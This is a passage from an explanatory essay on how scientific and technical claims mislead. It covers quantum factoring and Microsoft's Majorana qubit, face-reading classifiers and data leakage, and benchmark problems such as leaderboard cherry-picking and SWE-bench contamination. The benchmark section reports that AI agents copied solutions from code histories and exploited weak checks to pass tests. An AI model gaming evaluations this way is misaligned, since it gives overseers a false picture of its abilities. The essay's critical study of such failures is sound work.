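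Classical factoring has meanwhile improved. The two records of September 2026, for numbers of 260 and 270 digits, came from running known methods more efficiently. Weis (2026) published both factors of the larger number in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that he used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two savings in attacking older 1,024-bit keys, neither of which threatens 2,048-bit keys.

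*Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the classical factoring record at 896 bits and the record for Shor's method on real hardware at the number 21, which has five bits. It also estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor classically than the 896-bit number. At Weis's rate, factoring the key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

Even the claim that a quantum computer has factored 21 is doubtful. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, argued in 2025 that nobody had done it without using knowledge of the answer to simplify the program. By his count, factoring 21 without that shortcut takes about a hundred times as many of the most error-prone operations as factoring 15. Quantum computers can improve without setting factoring records, because Shor's method fails almost completely until errors are rare. The largest number factored could therefore stay tiny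 for years while the hardware improves, then rise quickly.

### Microsoft and the Majorana

Microsoft hopes to avoid most errors with a different kind of qubit. In theory, electrons in a very cold superconducting wire can act together as a pair of Majorana quasiparticles, one at each end. Microsoft's topological qubit would store information jointly in separated Majoranas, so a disturbance in one place could not easily corrupt it. Majoranas are hard to identify because ordinary flaws in the wire can produce very similar electrical signals.

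In 2018 a team at Delft led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who also worked for Microsoft, reported in *Nature* that a wire's conductance had levelled off at exactly the value that theory predicted for a Majorana. Two former members of Kouwenhoven's laboratory, the physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the data and found that the team had left out measurements that did not fit. In the full data, the conductance rose above the predicted value. The team retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for insufficient rigour. Independent experts found no sign that the team had intended to deceive, and thought it had been carried away by results it wanted to see.

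In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first processor powered by topological qubits. The paper that *Nature* published that day, *Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices* (2025), described only a way to measure, in a single attempt, whether the number of electrons in a wire is odd or even. A topological computer would need to do this, but the paper said that the measurement could not by itself show whether the states it detected were topological. *Nature*'s editors said the same in a note published with the referees' reports. A sympathetic expert told the Science Media Centre that Microsoft had built "roughly one half of one qubit".

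In a further experiment that July, a Microsoft prototype distinguished between the two basic measurements a topological qubit needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype* (2025), the researchers acknowledged that some non-topological systems could imitate the result.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2026 from Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews. His paper, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, reanalysed Microsoft's data from the *Nature* paper. A topological qubit needs a gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no states for stray electrons to occupy. Microsoft had used an automatic procedure to find settings with a gap, then made its measurements at those settings. Legg found that, for one device, whether the procedure reported a gap depended on how the contacts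 were adjusted. The raw data, which the *Nature* paper had not shown, seemed to contain many low-energy states where the gap should have been.

He also found mistakes in the code. Once he corrected them, one device had larger promising regions that the team had never tried. If Microsoft was right, its signal should have appeared there too, so the team had missed a test that could have proved the company wrong.

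Microsoft's team replied in the same journal that the procedure was only a way to tune the device, and that the later measurements would not have shown such a clear signal without a gap. It admitted a coding bug but said correcting it changed the estimated gap very little at more than 96% of the points. It also complained that Legg had offered no complete alternative explanation of the data. Legg hasn't shown what causes the signal and doesn't claim to. But since ordinary defects have produced false signs of Majoranas before, Microsoft has to rule them out, and it has not yet convinced outside experts that it has. In *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026), Frolov says the paper probably needs retracting.

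By then Microsoft had announced Majorana 2. *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026) says that the company replaced the aluminium superconductor with lead, reported that its qubits lasted between 20 seconds and a minute, and promised a practical computer by 2029. Microsoft's strongest outside support comes from DARPA, which moved it to the final phase of a programme for assessing quantum computers after DARPA's experts saw confidential results that other physicists can't examine. *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agency will now have access to the hardware too. People without that access would find a calculation on several working qubits more convincing.

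### Error correction

Most other companies accept that their qubits will make errors and try to correct them. This helps only if the parts are reliable enough to begin with. An ordinary computer, for example, can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 10% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if the chance is 60%, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

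Correcting errors is harder with qubits, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it directly destroys it. Engineers instead spread one "logical" qubit over a grid of physical ones and repeatedly check whether neighbouring qubits are consistent. These checks are also prone to error, so in the most widely studied design, a larger grid is better than a smaller one only if the physical error rate is below roughly 1%. Some sceptics, such as the Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai, argued that noise would prevent quantum computers from ever reaching that threshold.

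In 2023 Google reported that a 5-by-5 grid of qubits had a slightly lower error rate than a 3-by-3 one, about 2.9% per cycle of checks instead of 3.0%. On its Willow chip in 2024, each step from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 to 7-by-7 cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest grid had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. In 2025 a Chinese group found a smaller improvement on its own superconducting chip, a factor of about 1.4 per step. A Harvard-led team reported that larger grids also reduced errors in a machine that used atoms held in place by lasers.

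These results have held up better than the claims of quantum advantage, partly because they don't depend on how well classical computers perform. The researchers compared a larger grid with a smaller one on the same hardware, so no future classical program can change the outcome.

Google is still far from one error in a million cycles. Getting there from 0.143% would take about ten more steps at the same rate of improvement, which means a 27-by-27 grid. Each logical qubit would then need 1,457 physical qubits, including those that do the checking. Google's 2024 experiment only stored information, whereas a useful computer also has to calculate with many logical qubits at once.

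### The evidence in late 2026

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a quantum advantage that addressed the problem of checking a quantum computer's output (IBM, 2026). Their paper is titled "Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity" (Davison, 2026). The researchers ran programs made mostly of operations that a classical computer can simulate easily, with enough others added to make the whole program hard to simulate. Checks built into the programs detected errors, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy of the output without simulating it.

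IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two more claims from the same month. In one, the companies Qedma and BlueQubit and the Japanese institute RIKEN said they had observed quantum phenomena that the leading classical simulations could not reproduce. For the other, the company Algorithmiq validated the process of computation instead of comparing the answer with a classical one.

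All this makes it easier to believe that the quantum computers gave accurate answers, but it can't show that no classical program will match them. In June 2023 IBM reported that a 127-qubit machine had produced accurate results beyond exact classical simulation, and within weeks other researchers had reproduced them on ordinary computers, including a laptop. Greene (2026) reports in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that this time IBM has invited attempts to prove it wrong. A public tracker also compares such claims with the best classical methods. The claims will become more credible if they survive several years of serious attempts to refute them.

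Code-breaking needs a much bigger machine. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits of the quality then expected. Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million in 2025, mainly through better algorithms and error correction. Martin (*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026) still describes code-breaking quantum computers as a future technology, but notes that someone could record encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists.

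Recent AI-assisted research is another reason to replace older encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased AI models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They plan to finish moving their own systems to such cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

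## How does machine learning produce pseudoscience?

Machine learning produces pseudoscience when researchers treat a program's high test score as proof that it measures what its labels name, and keep defending that conclusion after critics find a simpler explanation. The best-known cases are programs that supposedly read criminality or sexual orientation from a face. They often sorted the photographs as well as their makers reported, but some or all of that success may have come from how people took the photographs. In other fields, researchers have reported impressive accuracy that disappeared once someone corrected a testing error.

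### Right answers for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. Its developers might give it photographs labelled "criminal" or "non-criminal", and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test it on labelled photographs it hasn't seen.

This procedure gives the classifier no information about what the labels mean. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) imagine a collection in which every criminal wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A classifier could score 100% using only the hats, even on the test photographs, because they come from the same collection. Statisticians call the hat a confounder, something that varies with the label and could produce the result by itself.

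Confounders in real datasets are harder to spot. In 2020 Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported that their classifier could tell criminals from non-criminals with 97% accuracy. Their images of criminals came from an American government collection of police mugshots, and those of non-criminals from five other collections. The mugshots were printed pictures that had all been rephotographed with one model of camera, while the other images were direct photographs of people. The two groups of images were also originally in different file formats.

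Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate mugshots in the government collection from ordinary photographs in another, with about 96% accuracy. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection. Probably few or none of the people pictured had convictions, but the classifier labelled 63% of them criminal. The journal retracted Hashemi and Hall's paper because they hadn't sought ethics approval, not because of its method, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*.

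### Criminals from identity photographs

An earlier study avoided some of these mistakes. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend an experiment on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or visible scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals. Their best classifier was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for calling everybody a non-criminal. They reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips, slightly closer-set eyes, and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

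The photographs of criminals came from the police. Wu and Zhang collected the others from the web, where organisations such as law firms and estate agents had posted most of them. A man posing for his employer's website has a reason to look friendly, and a slight smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, which would produce two of the three differences. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look, but a classifier could use that too. The labels were also doubtful, since 330 of the "criminals" were wanted suspects, who had not necessarily been convicted.

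Wu and Zhang tried to disprove their own result by giving the photographs random labels and training the classifiers again. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a real difference between criminal and non-criminal faces could explain the original result. This was a good check for overfitting, in which a program memorises quirks of individual photographs. But shuffling the labels also mixed police photographs with web photographs in both groups, so it removed the confounder along with the supposed effect. They needed a negative control that kept the difference in source. A negative control runs the whole procedure on a case where the claimed effect is known to be absent. For example, they could have tested whether the classifier could tell apart non-criminals from two different sources.

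In their reply, Wu and Zhang admitted that accepting convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". They also said they could not control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they did. They insisted that they had only wanted to see whether a machine could form first impressions of faces as people do. But they had written in the paper that the results "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces. This looks like the motte and bailey, since they made a bold claim in the paper and retreated to a safer one when criticised. The safer claim doesn't fit the experiment either, because the labels came from police records, not people's impressions.

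### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford published a study of more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. Shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The figure for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. People who judged the photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth affect both the shape of the face and sexual orientation. In a draft they wrote that the results gave this theory "strong support", but they softened this to "consistent with" in the published version.

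Grooming offers a simpler explanation. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell report a survey of 8,000 Americans, who answered 77 yes-or-no questions about themselves. Straight women were more likely to wear eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men were more likely to wear glasses than straight men. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based on eyeshadow alone picked correctly 63% of the time. Using seven questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, almost as accurate as the face classifier. A rule based on height, a physical trait, was right only 51% of the time. The researchers also suspected that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger. Grooming could therefore account for the classifier's result, but the survey can't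 confirm that it did, because it didn't cover the photographs the classifier had used.

Kosinski and Wang replied in *Author Note* that their software was built to recognise the same person in different photographs, so it should mostly ignore changeable things like pose and make-up. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by another researcher, Tom White, who could tell from the same software's output which way the head was turned in all 576 test photographs. Kosinski and Wang also said that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men, but an outline changes with the camera angle too.

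Later studies with new photographs settled part of the argument. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 dating photographs from many countries and scored 68% for men and 77% for women. He then reduced each picture to a grid of 5 by 5 coloured squares, too coarse to show the shape of a jaw, and still scored 63% and 72%. The outline of the face was among the worst clues in his study, although it had been among the best in the original. But some of his results contradicted the critics. The angle of the head was only weakly related to orientation, and a classifier for men still scored 67% when he made glasses or facial hair equally common in both groups.

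Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered the faces in photographs until only a thin border of background remained. A classifier still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. It also did so from just three numbers per photograph, the brightness of its red, green and blue.

Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. They are right that photographs people post of themselves contain information about sexual orientation. But hormones in the womb don't affect the background of a photograph, so these results weaken the case that the information lies in the bones of the face. The shape of the face may still contribute a little. Kosinski and Wang also seem right that the threat to privacy is much the same if the clues come from grooming.

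The original data are also disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman posted an anonymous re-analysis on his blog, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, but had not checked it himself. It reported that no score exceeded 57% when the analysis was rerun with the published data in shuffled order. The broader finding that photographs reveal sexual orientation doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because Leuner collected his own data.

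### Where the charge of physiognomy holds

Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, goes back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue that machine learning has revived it. They accept that the classifiers found real patterns, but object that a pattern alone doesn't show what caused it. Researchers who say that biology explains the pattern are therefore adding their own theory and presenting it as a finding from the data.

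Andrews and colleagues make a sound argument, and some of their examples are damning. A 2020 study claimed to detect autism from faces, but the people in its sample "autistic" photographs all appeared to have chromosomal disorders, which are different from autism. Another group built a lie detector for job interviews and reported high accuracy on the four people who took part. In 2024 Kosinski and two colleagues tried to predict people's politics from photographs while controlling for grooming and expression. Their predictions correlated at 0.22 with people's actual views, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Andrews and colleagues point out that the parts of the face that mattered most were the ones that change when somebody tilts their head.

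Some of their criticisms go too far. They say that nobody can control for overfitting with fewer than 2,000 photographs, but a test on unseen photographs can detect it in a collection of that size. They point to the white collars on Wu and Zhang's non-criminals, although Wu and Zhang had explained that they cropped out the clothes. They call the angle of the head and camera the strongest clue in the dating photographs, but Leuner's results cast doubt on this. They also partly blame weak peer review in machine learning, although both Wang and Kosinski's study and Hashemi and Hall's appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

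Their case about harm rests mainly on what could happen. They list proposed uses in policing, hiring and choosing military targets, and explain how a wrong theory could lead to false arrests or lost jobs. That is a good reason for caution, but they don't count how many people such programs have harmed. A program could also do more harm if it worked. By their figures, 63 countries outlawed homosexuality in 2024, and police there could find more gay people with an accurate classifier than with a useless one. Showing that a program is unscientific, or that it works, therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should build it.

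### Rare traits and lucky findings

Even a classifier that does measure a trait can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a program flags 90% of the people who have a trait (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 1% of people have the trait, this is what happens when it examines 10,000 of them:

| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
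| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people, or about 8%, have the trait. If half the people in the test had the trait, 90% of the flags would be right, so a score from an evenly balanced test is a poor guide to how the program will do on the street. The program would have to clear about 99.1% of the people without the trait for half its flags to be right at a 1% base rate.

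Wu and Zhang made this calculation themselves to calm their critics. Assuming a crime rate of 0.36% in China, they found that a man their classifier flagged had only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. This result is a good argument against letting the police use the program, and Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use. It doesn't answer the objection that the program may have detected where the photographs came from. Kosinski and Wang give a similar example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men, compared with seven if the 100 were picked at random, but the other 53 would be straight.

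Researchers can also find patterns by luck if they test enough traits. Suppose a team looks for signs of 18 personality traits in photographs and there are none to find. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 18 find nothing is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. That leaves about a 60% chance of at least one false finding, which the team might publish without mentioning the other 17 tests.

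Personality traits overlap, so real tests are rarely independent and the true figure will differ. The team can still keep the overall risk to 5% or less by dividing the threshold by 18, so that only results significant at about the 0.28% level count. It can also repeat the successful test on new people, where a false finding has at most a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding again.

### Data leakage

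Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during training or analysis that it would not have in real use. To avoid it, researchers should set some data aside, make every decision using only the rest, and test the finished model on the data they set aside. They often break this rule without noticing.

Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements of each, all pure noise. By luck, about 59 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 16 of the 20 patients. The researcher keeps those 59, then sets five patients aside as a test. On average, each of the 59 will predict the diagnosis correctly for about 80% of the test patients, because the researcher used those patients' data to select it. If the researcher had set the five aside before choosing the measurements, the average would have been 50%.

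Leakage has other common forms. Test cases may get into the training set, as in the earlier example of the tumour scans. A model may also "predict" high blood pressure from a list of medicines that includes pills for high blood pressure. In forecasting, researchers may train a model on data from later years and then test it on earlier ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews of published research and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. A table in their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), shows how common errors were in some of these reviews:

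| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 |
| Medicine (2021 review) | 24 | 21 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |

These figures don't give a rate for science as a whole, since Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already found leakage. They also don't show how many of the papers reached a wrong conclusion, because a leak may inflate a score only slightly. But the problem is widespread. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

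Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted risk factors. Kapoor and Narayanan checked four papers that made this claim and found leakage in all of them. In one, the researchers had filled the many gaps in their data, such as missing economic figures, with estimates based on the whole data set, including the part meant for testing. The estimates therefore contained information about the answers, which the complex models were good at picking up. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

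Language models have a version of this problem called contamination, in which test questions or answers were in a model's training data.

### Emotions and job interviews

Developers usually train emotion recognition software on faces that other people have labelled "angry" or "happy", or on actors pretending to feel those things. The software can therefore learn which faces look angry to an observer, which is different from learning who is angry. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions. They found that people scowl more often than chance when angry, but only about 30% of the time. Even a program that detected scowls perfectly would therefore miss most anger. The researchers also found that people scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating.

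Software that assesses job applicants on video can have the same weakness. If developers train it on managers' ratings of past employees, it learns what those managers liked, which may include an accent or a confident manner. Its scores can also depend on things unrelated to the job. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested interview software from a Munich company and found that an applicant's personality scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. An article from the McGill Office for Science and Society describes a face-reading app whose assessment of the writer's temperament changed when he smiled. The American company HireVue, which both the McGill article and Andrews and colleagues criticise, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying that the analysis added little to its predictions.

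The European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, not a program that looks for anger in written text. The act's preamble cites doubts about the science as one reason, including that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The act also bans using biometric data to deduce someone's sexual orientation or political opinions, and using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Other recruitment software is mostly legal but counts as high-risk. Its makers will have to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight when that part of the act takes effect.

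### What evidence would be convincing

Anyone who claims to detect a trait has to define it first. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he does it, in prison and after his release. It's hard to say which of these shows a criminal's face, and the law varies between places and over time. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that a general detector of criminality is impossible. That seems right if such a detector is supposed to find a criminal nature in the face. But a program that could only tell whether someone was a young man would predict convictions better than chance, because courts convict young men more often than other people. A detector of criminality would have to beat this baseline, using photographs that differ only in the trait.

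Bowyer and colleagues suggest two ways to get comparable photographs of people with and without criminal records. Researchers could use pairs of identical twins, only one of whom has a record. They could also crop two similar-looking people from the same group photograph, such as a sports team's, so that the camera, lighting and occasion are the same. Somebody else should hold the test photographs and limit the number of attempts, because a team that keeps adjusting its program until the score rises is fitting it to the test. The program should then work on people from another place, and its makers should report what share of the people it flags would have criminal records, given how common such records are in the population.

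All this would show only that the program predicts the trait. A claim about the cause needs separate evidence. To test whether hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation, researchers would have to measure those hormones, or something closely tied to them, and follow the children into adulthood.

Some programs that analyse faces have a sounder scientific basis. Many genetic disorders, including Down syndrome, affect the face in ways that doctors can describe and partly explain. Software can use a photograph of a child to suggest which disorder the child may have, and a genetic test can then show whether the suggestion was right.

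## How can a benchmark or a published comparison mislead?

A benchmark score or published comparison can be accurate and still mislead, because someone chose the task, the system to compare against and which results to publish. In 1991 David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, wrote a sarcastic guide to misleading people on purpose, *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*. It mocked colleagues who worked on parallel computers, which split a job among many processors and then often struggled to beat the best conventional supercomputers.

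Most of Bailey's advice is still in use, though some applied only to the machines of the day, such as ways to make a Cray supercomputer run slowly. He told readers to compare their 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit ones, since a computer can do arithmetic about twice as fast with numbers half as long, though less precisely. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia showed a chart in which its chips' AI performance rose a thousandfold in eight years. According to the chart's labels, the oldest chip used 16-bit numbers and the newest used 4-bit ones, which probably accounts for about a factor of four. Bailey also suggested estimating results for a big machine from a small one, and Google's figure of 10,000 years for a supercomputer to match its quantum chip was also an estimate. As a last resort, he suggested showing videos and not talking about performance.

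*Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) gives examples from peer-reviewed papers. In one, researchers compared a parallel computer with a conventional one on a military program, with between 20 and 9,600 objects to process. With 20 objects, the conventional computer took 16 seconds and the parallel one more than eight minutes. The conventional computer was faster at every size tested up to 990 objects. The parallel computer was faster only at 9,600, where it took 32 minutes and the conventional one supposedly needed over three hours. The researchers had estimated the three hours from a smaller run, using a program they hadn't optimised for the conventional computer. Their graph joined the last two points with straight lines, so the parallel computer appeared faster across almost the whole width of the graph. Bailey blamed enthusiasm and sloppy habits more than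 dishonesty.

### Weak opponents

Researchers still often compare a new program with an old or badly tuned one, as Bailey described. Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed vary over space and time. Conventional programs solve them accurately but often slowly, so researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers, published by April 2023, that claimed to beat a conventional program on equations of this kind. In 60 of them (79%), the baseline used for comparison was weak.

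Many of the papers compared a rough answer from a network with a precise one from a conventional program. But conventional programs can also give quick, rough answers. Suppose a program simulates a square of fluid on a grid of 64 by 64 points. A grid of 16 by 16 has a sixteenth as many points, and the program can usually take time steps four times as long, so it runs about 64 times faster but gives a less accurate answer. A fair test compares the network and the conventional program at equal accuracy or equal running time. Other papers compared the network with a slow conventional method when much faster ones were available.

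McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers with better baselines, and the conventional program did better in seven. One widely cited paper had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster, but against a better baseline it was only seven times faster. Another network, reported as 24 times faster, turned out to be ten times slower. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known papers about simple shapes, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also noticed that papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speedup is a reason to check the baseline.

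Researchers also tend not to mention when a network loses to a conventional program. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 80% had an abstract that compared the network's speed or use of computing power with a conventional program's. McGreivy and Hakim also took a random sample of 60 papers about a kind of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional programs. Only 8% of those made the comparison in the abstract, so someone who read only abstracts would think networks nearly always win.

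### The best of many tries

A company can also mislead people by entering a contest many times and publishing only its best result. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where visitors see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. Each model's score is based on these votes and the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

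Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and luck typically moves each measured score up or down by about 10 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1215, and the best of 27 would score about 1220. If a rival enters a single model with a true score of 1210, the best of the company's ten copies will beat it about two times in three, even though the rival's model is better.

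Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error bars of the two scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between noisy scores will publish whichever happened to be higher.

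LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new people voted. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

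New votes correct for luck, but the model on the leaderboard may still differ from the one customers get. Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version released to the public ranked about 32nd when it was added later. Several of the researchers who criticised the leaderboard are employees of Cohere, which competes on it, but LMArena didn't dispute that companies could test many versions privately.

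### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for two years the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and then hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after engineers had removed problems that seemed unfair, and stopped using it in February 2026.

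OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59%. In one case, the tests would work only if the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description didn't mention. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description had left out. The 59% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the ones most likely to be faulty.

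The benchmark also suffered from contamination. OpenAI asked three models, its own GPT-5.2 and one each from Anthropic and Google, about the problems and found that each could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. Given only a problem's reference number, Google's model repeated details of the description and the exact repair. Faulty tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so the score no longer measured how well a model could program. Memory helps most on the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it remembered an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

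OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed all the others. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, a model might have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from the task description.

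Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own scores but still report those scores. He also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that models did much better on programming questions that resembled their training data than on others. This suggests memorisation, though questions that appear all over the web may also be easier.

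Writing new questions is a more direct check. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match a popular school-level benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Contamination can therefore inflate some scores a lot and others hardly at all, and a model that has memorised some answers may still have learned other things.

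### Scores without the work

AI agents, which can open files and run programs, may also find the answer during the test. Programming benchmarks often use bugs that somebody has already fixed, and software projects keep a history of every change, which can include the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from these histories.

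Looking through the code's history is good practice for a human engineer, but the history won't yet contain a solution to a customer's new bug, so a model that relied on copying fixes from it would do much worse in real use. This copying is a form of data leakage in which the information reaches the model during the test rather than during training. Agents can also exploit weak scoring, for example by changing code just enough to satisfy an incomplete check. Testers can catch some of this by reading the record of what an agent did, or by removing the history and running the test again.

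### Counting predictions as discoveries

A large total can impress readers even when nobody has checked what it counts. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it called equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. These were predictions. GNoME proposed arrangements of atoms, and conventional calculations estimated whether each would be stable or tend to break down into other substances. About 380,000 passed the strictest version of this check. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of those, or about 0.2%.

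In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 380,000. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known substances, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for most uses. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for substances that have some use.

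The calculations can also count one substance several times. In many real crystals, two similar metals occupy the same positions at random. GNoME gives every atom a fixed place, so it may list several ordered arrangements of what would be a single mixed substance in the laboratory. A related problem affected a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, which reported at the same time that it had made 41 new compounds. A group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known substances with randomly mixed atoms.

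DeepMind stood by its paper, and the critics didn't show that the list was useless. A chemist looking for a better battery material may find 380,000 candidates useful, even if most of them fail. But the length of the list is weak evidence of how many will work. DeepMind could have picked 100 at random, asked an outside laboratory to try to make them, and reported how many attempts succeeded.

### Right once, or right every time

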